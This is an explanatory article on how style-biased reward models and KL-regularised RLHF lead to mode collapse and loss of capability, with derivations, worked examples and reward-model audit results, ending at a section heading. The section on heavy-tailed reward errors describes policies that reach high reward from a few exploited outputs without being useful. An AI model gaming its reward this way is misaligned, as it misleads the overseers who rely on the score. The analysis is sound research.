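# Mode collapse from reward models that favour one style, and its cost in capability

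## Reward models, style and mode collapse: the terms and the claim

Mode collapse happens when a generative model's outputs concentrate on a few patterns even though many others would be valid. In language models, it often follows training to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. One explanation is that if the reward model favours one style of writing, training may push that style into nearly every answer and reduce what the language model can do.

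*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, retells an early example that janus heard from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. While Christiano worked at OpenAI, a team there accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. After that, whatever prompt the team gave it, the model ended up describing a wedding party. The plot mostly got there by reasonable steps, but in at least one case the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

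This anecdote is second-hand. The retelling is hedged with "something like this" and includes no samples or scores. According to Christiano, the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. The general setting is better documented. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), a group at OpenAI that included Christiano, used human judgements to train a language model to continue text with positive sentiment. It is unclear whether the wedding model came from that project.

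A wedding is a good ending for a story, so someone reading a single continuation would find nothing wrong with it, and its score was presumably high. Someone would have to read many continuations, perhaps fifty, to notice that the same ending keeps recurring.

### How post-training works

A base model has learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and the privileges of farmers under a plant-breeding treaty. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, replies in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.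 Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, needed only about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert's summary.

Then come comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

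$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If their scores differ by one point, the chance that the rater prefers the higher-scored answer is about 73%. The fit uses only the raters' choices, not their reasons. If raters tend to pick longer or warmer answers, the score will tend to rise with length or warmth, whether or not those raters would defend that as a rule.

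In the reinforcement learning stage the model, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Without a brake the policy could drift into any text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model:

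$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller β lets the reward move the policy further from the reference model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. Mode collapse was therefore a recognised hazard of the method. The best policy for this objective has an exact formula, so we can partly calculate how far the penalty can prevent collapse.

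Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in the same work. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. Mathematically, DPO has the same objective as RLHF, but the reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities. If the comparisons favour one style, the model can therefore learn that preference through either method.

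Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, meaning automatic checks such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training specialist models and then distilling them into a single one. The reward model is one of many influences on models trained in these ways, so it may not be the cause when they lose variety.

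### What counts as style

Style here means the wording, length, format and tone of a response, which can change while the content stays the same. Lambert imagines two replies that give nearly identical advice to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one first calls the stress a normal reaction, then recommends a single practice run and some rest. Format can differ just as much. A question about sleeping better might get one plain sentence or a plan with headings, bold labels and lists.

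Preference training visibly changes these features. Lambert compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B answer a question about what RLHF is. The SFT version writes four plain paragraphs. The version further trained with DPO gives similar information, but breaks it into numbered points with bold labels, adds lists of applications and challenges, and is much longer.

Style and content overlap, as that example suggests, since a list of challenges is also information. The overlap is greater in the wedding party example, because a wedding is a subject, not a style in the ordinary sense. The reward model scored tone, and training favoured the subject that produced that tone most reliably.

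### Mode collapse and output diversity

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. The phrase "mode collapse" came to language models from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that tended to produce only a few kinds of picture. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines it as the policy settling on a small set of high-reward responses while suppressing equally valid alternatives. A model that names Paris every time someone asks for the capital of France has not collapsed, because no other answer is equally valid. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the model with a target, and counts the model as collapsed when its outputs resemble one another more than the target's outputs do. By that test, some models vary too much instead.

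Output diversity can mean variety in words, in meaning or in both. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models. They measured diversity in words by counting distinct word sequences. To measure diversity in meaning, they turned each output into a vector that represents its sense and averaged the distances between vectors. On story-writing prompts, the word score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning version, called Think, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting repeated phrases alone would have suggested that diversity had improved, even though the stories had become more alike in meaning.

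Variety among outputs for one prompt also differs from variety across prompts. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the diversity within each group of 16, averaged over the prompts. Across-input diversity is the diversity of a set made up of one output from every prompt. A model that had memorised one good paragraph for each question would score zero on per-input diversity but could still score well on across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues link mode collapse most closely to a fall in across-input diversity, since this suggests that the model keeps to one style even when the prompt changes, as in the wedding example.

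Both measures need many outputs at once, which is one reason ordinary testing can miss collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no metric that grades outputs one at a time will detect it, because the collapsed outputs are good on the qualities such metrics measure. The writer Gwern similarly argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the problem persists because the default answer often gets better and the loss appears only across a whole corpus.

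### Model collapse and low temperature

"Model collapse" is a different phenomenon, which happens when developers train each generation of a model on text or images that the previous generation produced. It doesn't require a reward model. Rare cases drop out and the spread of outputs shrinks with every round. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that the variance goes to zero in the simplest mathematical version, where each generation is trained only on its predecessor's output. Specialists mix up the two names too. The website of the research group EleutherAI lists one study of fine-tuning as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, while the ICLR conference's website lists it as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. The two phenomena are also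 connected, since Gwern notes that developers often train new models on ChatGPT's text, and that those models then imitate its sameness without any RLHF of their own.

Mode collapse is also different from the repetition caused by a low sampling temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a finished model picks each token. At a low value, the model picks the most likely token nearly every time, and at a high value it picks others more often. Lowering the temperature makes any model repetitive, and raising it again undoes the effect. janus tried raising it on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that answered the question "are bugs real?" with almost the same paragraph each time at the ordinary setting of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, but until then it kept close to the same message, that there is no universal answer. janus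 later learned that OpenAI had apparently not used RLHF on this model, so the test shows what collapse looks like but not what causes it.

### Accuracy and coverage

"Capability" has two senses in this debate, and a model can gain in one while it loses in the other.

Accuracy is how often a single attempt is right. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model had an accuracy of 56% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and the Think version had 93%.

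Coverage is the range of valid outputs a model can produce when someone samples it repeatedly or asks it for something else. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) mention the example of proposing hypotheses in *Spectrum Tuning*. A scientist who wants to test every plausible explanation gets little from one good hypothesis phrased a hundred ways. For tasks where a program can check validity, *Spectrum Tuning* measures coverage by drawing 100 outputs and counting the distinct valid ones.

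Where answers are either right or wrong, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats a fall in pass@k, for k above one, as a sign of lost diversity. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the two senses of capability rank the models differently. Think solved 87.7% of the problems in one attempt, against 81.2% for Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a reasoning trace. With 16 attempts, Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%, a small margin of about four problems out of 164. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reversal to Think's extra samples repeating the same solutions.

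Coverage also depends on steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a style or viewpoint when the prompt asks for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may suggest a recipe with meat by default but should switch once told that the user is vegan. A narrow default does little harm if anyone can override it. The loss is more serious if the model can no longer respond in other ways, and its default responses alone don't show whether it can.

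### The claim

In these terms, the claim that biased reward models cause mode collapse and damage capability is a chain of three links:

1. Reward models, or the human comparisons behind them, score one style above others when the content is equally good.
2. Training amplifies the preference, so that a small advantage in score becomes a large majority of the outputs.
3. Capability falls, in accuracy or in coverage.

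Each step in the causal chain needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail. A biased reward model may do little harm if the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. A model may write everything in one voice and still solve as many problems as before. Capability may also fall for reasons unrelated to reward, such as a narrow set of example answers in SFT. The wedding story, if accurate, supports amplification, since a reward for cheerfulness led the model to put the same party in every plot. It is weak evidence of lost capability, because nobody reports testing whether the model could still write a sad scene, such as a funeral, when asked.

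Post-training is also meant to narrow a model's outputs to some extent. Dierking and colleagues describe its purpose as making desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. Wrong answers vary a lot, so removing many of them would lower a diversity score even if the correct answers stayed just as varied. The Olmo 3 base model got roughly half of its 16 attempts at a GSM8K problem right, while the finished versions got about 15 right. To separate the effect of removing errors from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only correct outputs. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions about things like format, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. On HumanEval, less than 10% remained, although Think's correct programs were still much alike in structure according to measures designed for code.

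## Theory: how a small preference for one style becomes near-certainty

If training worked perfectly, the resulting policy would follow an exact formula that depends on the reward, the reference model and the weight β. We can use this formula to calculate how common a favoured style would become. If we also assume how often each style is right, we can calculate when capability would fall.

### The optimal policy and the odds rule

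Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\times\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls this the "reward-tilted reference". It is optimal because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy doesn't affect the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treats this kind of training as matching a target distribution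 determined by the reward, the reference model and β.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right),\qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

A reward gap of Δ therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. When β is small, even a small preference can have a large effect.

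Suppose a model answers 10% of questions with a bulleted list and the rest in plain prose, and the reward model scores lists 0.5 higher than prose when the content is equally good. The odds of a list start at 1 to 9. Every list gets the same multiplier relative to prose, exp(0.5/β), so training multiplies the odds of a list by this amount. At β = 1 the multiplier is about 1.6, and lists rise to only about 15% of answers. At β = 0.1 it is about 148, and they rise to about 94%. At β = 0.05 it is about 22,000, and they rise to about 99.96%.

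A gap of 0.5 is a mild preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that raters pick the list about 62% of the time.

The penalty has so little effect here because lists already made up a tenth of the reference model's answers. A policy that writes only lists therefore has a KL divergence from the reference model of ln 10, about 2.3, however long the answers are. At β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the objective by 0.23, while the average reward rises by 0.45. The penalty is much better at stopping a policy from drifting into text that the reference model almost never writes.

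β means nothing without the scale of the reward, since halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. Still, the values in use can be very small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring of two otherwise equally likely answers about $2.6\times10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

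The formula never reduces a probability to exactly zero, so every answer that was possible under the reference model remains possible at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. But at β = 0.05, only about four in 10,000 answers in the example are prose, which anyone using the model would call collapse.

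### A bonus for typical text

Lists earned a fixed bonus in that example. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, consider a bonus that grows with how predictable an answer is. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, the log-probability under the reference model stands for its typicality, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. A positive α means that raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers, and Zhang and colleagues do estimate a positive α from human ratings.

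Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a factor of $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

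The last factor is the same for equally useful answers, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a reference model tells three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = β the power is 2, and the most common joke rises to 66%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the power is 6, and it rises to 95%, leaving about 4% and 0.4% for the others. The raters' mild preference for the familiar breaks the tie between the jokes, and optimisation amplifies that preference.

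The power can also be derived as the ratio of two weights in the training objective. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the negative KL divergence into the policy's entropy, a measure of its spread, plus the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model. The ordinary KL penalty therefore already favours typical text, with weight β, and balances this with an equal weight on entropy. Typicality bias raises the weight on typical text to α + β but leaves the weight on entropy at β, so the ratio becomes 1 + α/β.

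*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also finds, for a general reward, that adding a log-likelihood term to the reward is equivalent to changing the temperature of the reference model. This temperature acts on whole answers, but the temperature setting on a finished chatbot acts on one token at a time, so raising it does not exactly reverse the sharpening.

The size of the effect in practice is less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the per-token average, the power for an answer of $L$ tokens is 1 + α/(βL), which is much closer to 1 when the answer is several hundred tokens long. The effect may not vanish, because long answers can still differ enormously in total log-probability. But putting the published estimate of α into the joke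 calculation would not give a reliable prediction.

### What happens when rewards tie

In training on maths problems with verifiable rewards, every right answer usually scores 1 and every wrong answer 0. The reward gap between two right answers is then zero, and because exp(0) is 1, the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds at any value of β. If the reference model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, however weak the penalty.

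By their definition, a policy covers the good answers only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. The optimal policy can fail this test even with unlimited computing power and perfect training, because the lack of variety is part of the correct solution. Unlike most explanations of collapse, this one doesn't require a fault such as poor exploration or a badly chosen algorithm.

For tied rewards, however, "designed to mode collapse" is a strong description. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among the right answers, so within that set it is no more repetitive than the reference model. It adds imbalance only when rewards differ, and β then determines how much a reward advantage counts against a higher probability in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which one answer scored 1.0 and another 0.75, but the better one was about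 seven times rarer in the reference model. The formula predicts that the better answer becomes the more likely one when β falls below about 0.132. In their runs, the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

In their test on a language model, the outputs collapsed further than they would at the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most runs that was 1, which the base model already favoured.

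Dymetman offers an explanation for this sort of overshoot. With right-or-wrong rewards, as β shrinks towards zero the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among right answers intact. A real network may only be able to approximate that distribution, and a small β then favours approximations that are right more often over ones that better preserve the proportions. Dymetman's toy case has five possible answers, three of them correct, to which the filtered model gives probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy keeps almost exactly these proportions but is right 93% of the time. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its attempts. The varied policy scores higher on the objective when β is above about 0.064. Below that, the repetitive one scores higher, because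 its extra five points of accuracy outweigh its larger KL penalty.

This also helps clarify a disagreement about the penalty. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimises the "reverse" KL divergence from the policy to its target, which penalises a policy far more for producing what the target excludes than for leaving out what it includes. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the direction matters only when the policy is too inflexible to match the target, and that a flexible policy reaches the target with either direction. Dymetman, a co-author of Kruszewski and colleagues, also places the collapse in the inflexible case. The two groups may disagree more about how flexible a language model is in practice than about the mathematics, and that flexibility can't be determined from the formula.

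### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask whether a trained policy would reproduce the split when people disagree about which of two answers is better. In their starting example, 51% of raters prefer one response to a question and 49% prefer the other. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly gives the majority's choice a very slightly higher score. A policy that maximises that score without any penalty gives the majority's choice every time.

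A KL penalty softens this but makes the result depend on the reference model's probabilities. At β = 1, the policy's odds between two responses are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If 60% of raters prefer a response that the reference model produces only 10% of the time, the policy will produce it about 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, that rises to about 87%. To get 60%, the developer would have to set β to about 0.16, and a different question would need a different value. These figures assume a reward model that matches the raters' preferences exactly, so better data or a larger reward model would not help.

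Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse, in which the reference model favours one response so strongly that the raters' views hardly count. As evidence, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response in each pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains much of this imbalance, because a text's probability shrinks with every added token. That weakens the evidence somewhat, because users would notice how often the model expresses each opinion, and it can express two opinions equally often even when a particular paragraph expressing one is a billion times more probable than a particular paragraph expressing the other.

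Whether a policy should match the split among its raters depends on the question. An assistant that always recommends coffee because 60% of people prefer it to tea ignores the preference of the other 40%. But if 60% of raters correctly identify which of two proofs is valid, the assistant should still give the valid proof every time.

### Training without a penalty

Some developers leave the penalty out. Dymetman mentions recent work on long reasoning that recommends dropping it as unnecessarily conservative. With β at zero, the objective is the expected reward alone. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that this objective gives the policy an incentive to put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response.

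Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the policy gets there. They simplify the model to a direct choice between outcomes and follow the probabilities $p$ during idealised training. Write $a_i$ for the advantage of outcome $i$, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Then for any two outcomes

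$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability, because the policy learns only from what it samples, and it samples common outcomes more often. An outcome that is both good and common gets more reinforcement, which makes it more common still.

Suppose a model gives one right answer, A, 50% of the time, another right answer, B, 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A's term in the equation is 0.10 and B's is 0.06, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though both receive the same reward. The solution to the equation shows the ratio of A to B growing from 1.7 at the start to about 3.7 when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and to about 9.5 when it has fallen to 0.1%. The ratio has no upper limit, although it grows more and more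 slowly.

Sinha and colleagues say that this makes collapse unavoidable even when rewards are equal, but under their equation, if every available outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. Collapse requires either an outcome with a lower reward, which nearly always exists, or random variation in sampling to start the drift. Qwen's task of choosing 1 or 2 had such an outcome, since badly formatted replies scored zero.

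In another experiment, a policy learned to cross a grid towards either of two goals with the same reward. Thirty-five routes led to one goal and seven to the other. The policy reached both goals early in training, but by the end nearly all its runs went to the goal with more routes, despite a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A model could similarly converge on a style that it can express in many more ways than other styles.

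*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Turner and Einhorn, gives a toy model of the wedding story. A policy completes the sentence "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5, and starts with equal odds of each. Whenever it picks "party", its estimate of the usual reward drops, so the next "wedding" again exceeds the estimate and is reinforced further. After four attempts the probability of "wedding" is 88%, and it heads towards 100% however small the reward gap. Commenters objected that the estimate swings because the learning rate is fixed, and that this isn't what causes collapse. Turner stands by the mathematics under its assumptions, but now thinks RLHF is less responsible for collapse in language models than he did when he wrote the analysis.

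With a KL penalty in the objective, the drift stops at $\pi^*$ in the ideal case. If β is small, that may not be much of an improvement, as the example of the lists showed.

### When capability falls

So far the favoured style has been no better or worse than its rival. Whether its spread does harm depends on how the styles differ in capability.

In the example of lists and prose, suppose that lists lead to the right answer 50% of the time and prose 70%, perhaps because prose leaves more room for reasoning. Accuracy before training is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 70% = 68%. Training with β = 0.1 raises the share of lists to 94%, and accuracy drops to about 51%. If lists were instead right 70% of the time and prose 50%, training would raise the share of lists by the same amount, but accuracy would rise from 52% to about 69%.

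Coverage behaves differently. Suppose the model can solve some problems only in prose. Before training, ten attempts at such a problem are almost certain to include at least one in prose. After training at β = 0.1, the chance of that is about 44%. The chance of solving the problem can be no higher, and it is lower if some prose attempts fail. If 70% of prose attempts succeed, the chance of solving the problem is about one in three.

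| | Share of lists | Accuracy if lists are right 50% and prose 70% | Accuracy if lists are right 70% and prose 50% | Chance that ten attempts include prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 68% | 52% | nearly 100% |
| β = 1 | 15% | 67% | 53% | nearly 100% |
| β = 0.2 | 58% | 58% | 62% | 99.6% |
| β = 0.1 | 94% | 51% | 69% | 44% |
| β = 0.05 | 99.96% | 50% | 70% | 0.4% |

Accuracy can rise or fall, but the values in the last column only fall. A developer who tests single attempts on tasks that suit lists will see steady improvement, even as the model gradually stops solving the prose-only problems. Models trained with verifiable rewards often show a similar pattern. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it a central paradox of such training that success over several attempts frequently gets worse while single-attempt accuracy improves. Their observation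 doesn't show that style is the cause.

The table also shows that coverage can stay high as β falls and then drop quickly. At β = 0.2, most responses are already lists, but ten attempts still nearly always include at least one in prose. The chance of that falls below one half at β = 0.1 and almost to zero at β = 0.05.

The drop in accuracy depends on the assumption that the reward model scores style but not correctness. If right answers also earn a bonus of only 0.2, less than half the bonus for lists, the same formula at β = 0.1 gives an accuracy of about 89%. This is well above the starting 68%, even though lists are the less accurate style, but below the 94% expected without the style bonus. Training amplifies every feature that the reward model scores, including correctness. A biased reward can therefore leave the model more accurate than before training but less accurate than an unbiased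 reward would have made it, and a comparison before and after training would miss this loss. Accuracy is most likely to fall below its starting level where the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely as a protection against reward model errors. The penalty is commonly defended as a way to keep the policy near text on which the reward model is reliable. The result depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Extreme values are vanishingly rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and uncommon but not negligible in a heavy-tailed one.

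Suppose that one answer in a million from the reference model mistakenly gets a score of 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. If the tail is heavy enough that one answer in a trillion scores a million, a policy can gain the same 10 points by giving such answers once in 100,000 attempts, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. Even rarer answers with even higher scores can give the same gain with less divergence still. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence, while being no more useful than the reference model.

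Such a policy would not look collapsed, because nearly all its outputs would be ordinary and its high score would come from a few bizarre ones. A fixed bonus for a style, by contrast, is bounded and therefore light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy more and more useful. But they think the errors of real reward models are not independent of usefulness. Independence also fails when the bonus is for lists and lists are right less often than prose, because the error then favours worse answers.

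Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and a smaller model based on Pythia had a similar distribution of scores on random text. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of about 13 and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. Heavy tails therefore look more like a possible problem for future reward models than a fault of these two, and they don't explain sameness of style well.

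### Where real training departs from the formula

Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias they describe, but say it cannot remove it entirely because the target is itself biased. Some developers also adjust β during a run to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value, but capping the divergence at 1 would still let lists grow from 10% of answers to about 69%.

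Training can also miss the target in other ways. It reinforces only what the policy samples, so a style that never appears during training gains nothing from its bonus. The code may also apply a different penalty from the one in the equation. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used algorithm, may have accidentally estimated the forward KL divergence, which swaps the positions of the policy and the reference model. With that penalty, the optimal share of lists is 82% where the standard formula gives 94%, and 91% where the standard formula gives 99.96%.

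The theory's largest gap is that its formula treats each prompt separately, so the best policy for one has no bearing on the best policy for another. In a real network, the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. Rewarding lists on questions about travel can make lists more likely in a condolence letter, even if the reward model would have scored a list there badly. Rewards on some prompts can also hold back a habit that rewards on others encourage. The theory therefore explains how a style comes to dominate where it earns a bonus, but not how it spreads to prompts where it earns none, as when a wedding appears in the middle of an unrelated plot. That spread depends on how the network generalises.

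## Audits of reward models and preference data: which styles score higher

The calculations for lists and jokes assumed a half-point preference for lists and a positive α for typical text. Audits measure such preferences in real reward models, and in the preference data they learn from, by testing whether one style scores higher than another when the content is equally good.

### How an audit works

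An audit tries to change one feature of an answer and leave everything else alone. Simply comparing the scores of long and short answers isn't enough, because long answers may also contain more useful information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the health benefits of exercise. One answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a plain sentence, and the other puts the same three benefits in a numbered list. If a model scores the numbered version higher on most questions, it favours lists.

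Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to add a feature to each answer. Because a model also changes things it wasn't asked to change, such as clumsy phrases, they had it rewrite each altered answer to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. They made 100 pairs for each of five features, collected three human judgements on each pair, and tested four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

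The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer higher in 60.1%. People also preferred the lists, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vague claims, they differed more than half the time. The preference for lists therefore looks like a human preference that the reward models learned fairly accurately, but their preference for jargon and vagueness does not.

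Even a careful rewrite can change more than one feature. In the published example for length, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training", so the longer answer is also more technical and more detailed.

### When style and correctness conflict

Another kind of audit tests whether style can outweigh a factual error. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, pairs right answers with wrong ones. The right answer has the more elaborate style on the easy split, the styles match on the normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style on the hard split. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested three open reward models on RM-Bench, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports results for a fourth.

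| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF, 70 billion | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Uncorrected model in *Patterning in Practice* | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |

On the hard split, only INF scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and only slightly. FsfairX was almost exactly at chance, and the other two did worse than chance. The largest model was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell just as much between the easy and hard splits, by about 40 percentage points.

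Results for length alone varied more. On RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs, FsfairX was right 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. For GRM and INF, the difference was about one percentage point or less. A reward model can therefore seem free of length bias on one benchmark and still fail when a wrong answer has more detail and better formatting.

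Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which FsfairX scored a wrong answer above a correct one. The question was why leaves change colour in autumn. The correct answer explains in two plain sentences that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The wrong answer has bold text and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored it higher by only 0.016 points. By the odds rule, this gap multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by about 1.2 at β = 0.1, but by about six million at β = 0.001.

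Reward models respond to content when the answers are similar in style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs answers that meet a particular user's requirements with similarly worded answers that don't. The reward models' preferences persisted after paraphrasing, which suggests they didn't rely on stock phrases. But because the paired answers are similar in style, the benchmark doesn't test how the same models would choose if the worse answer looked much better.

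### Typical text in HelpSteer

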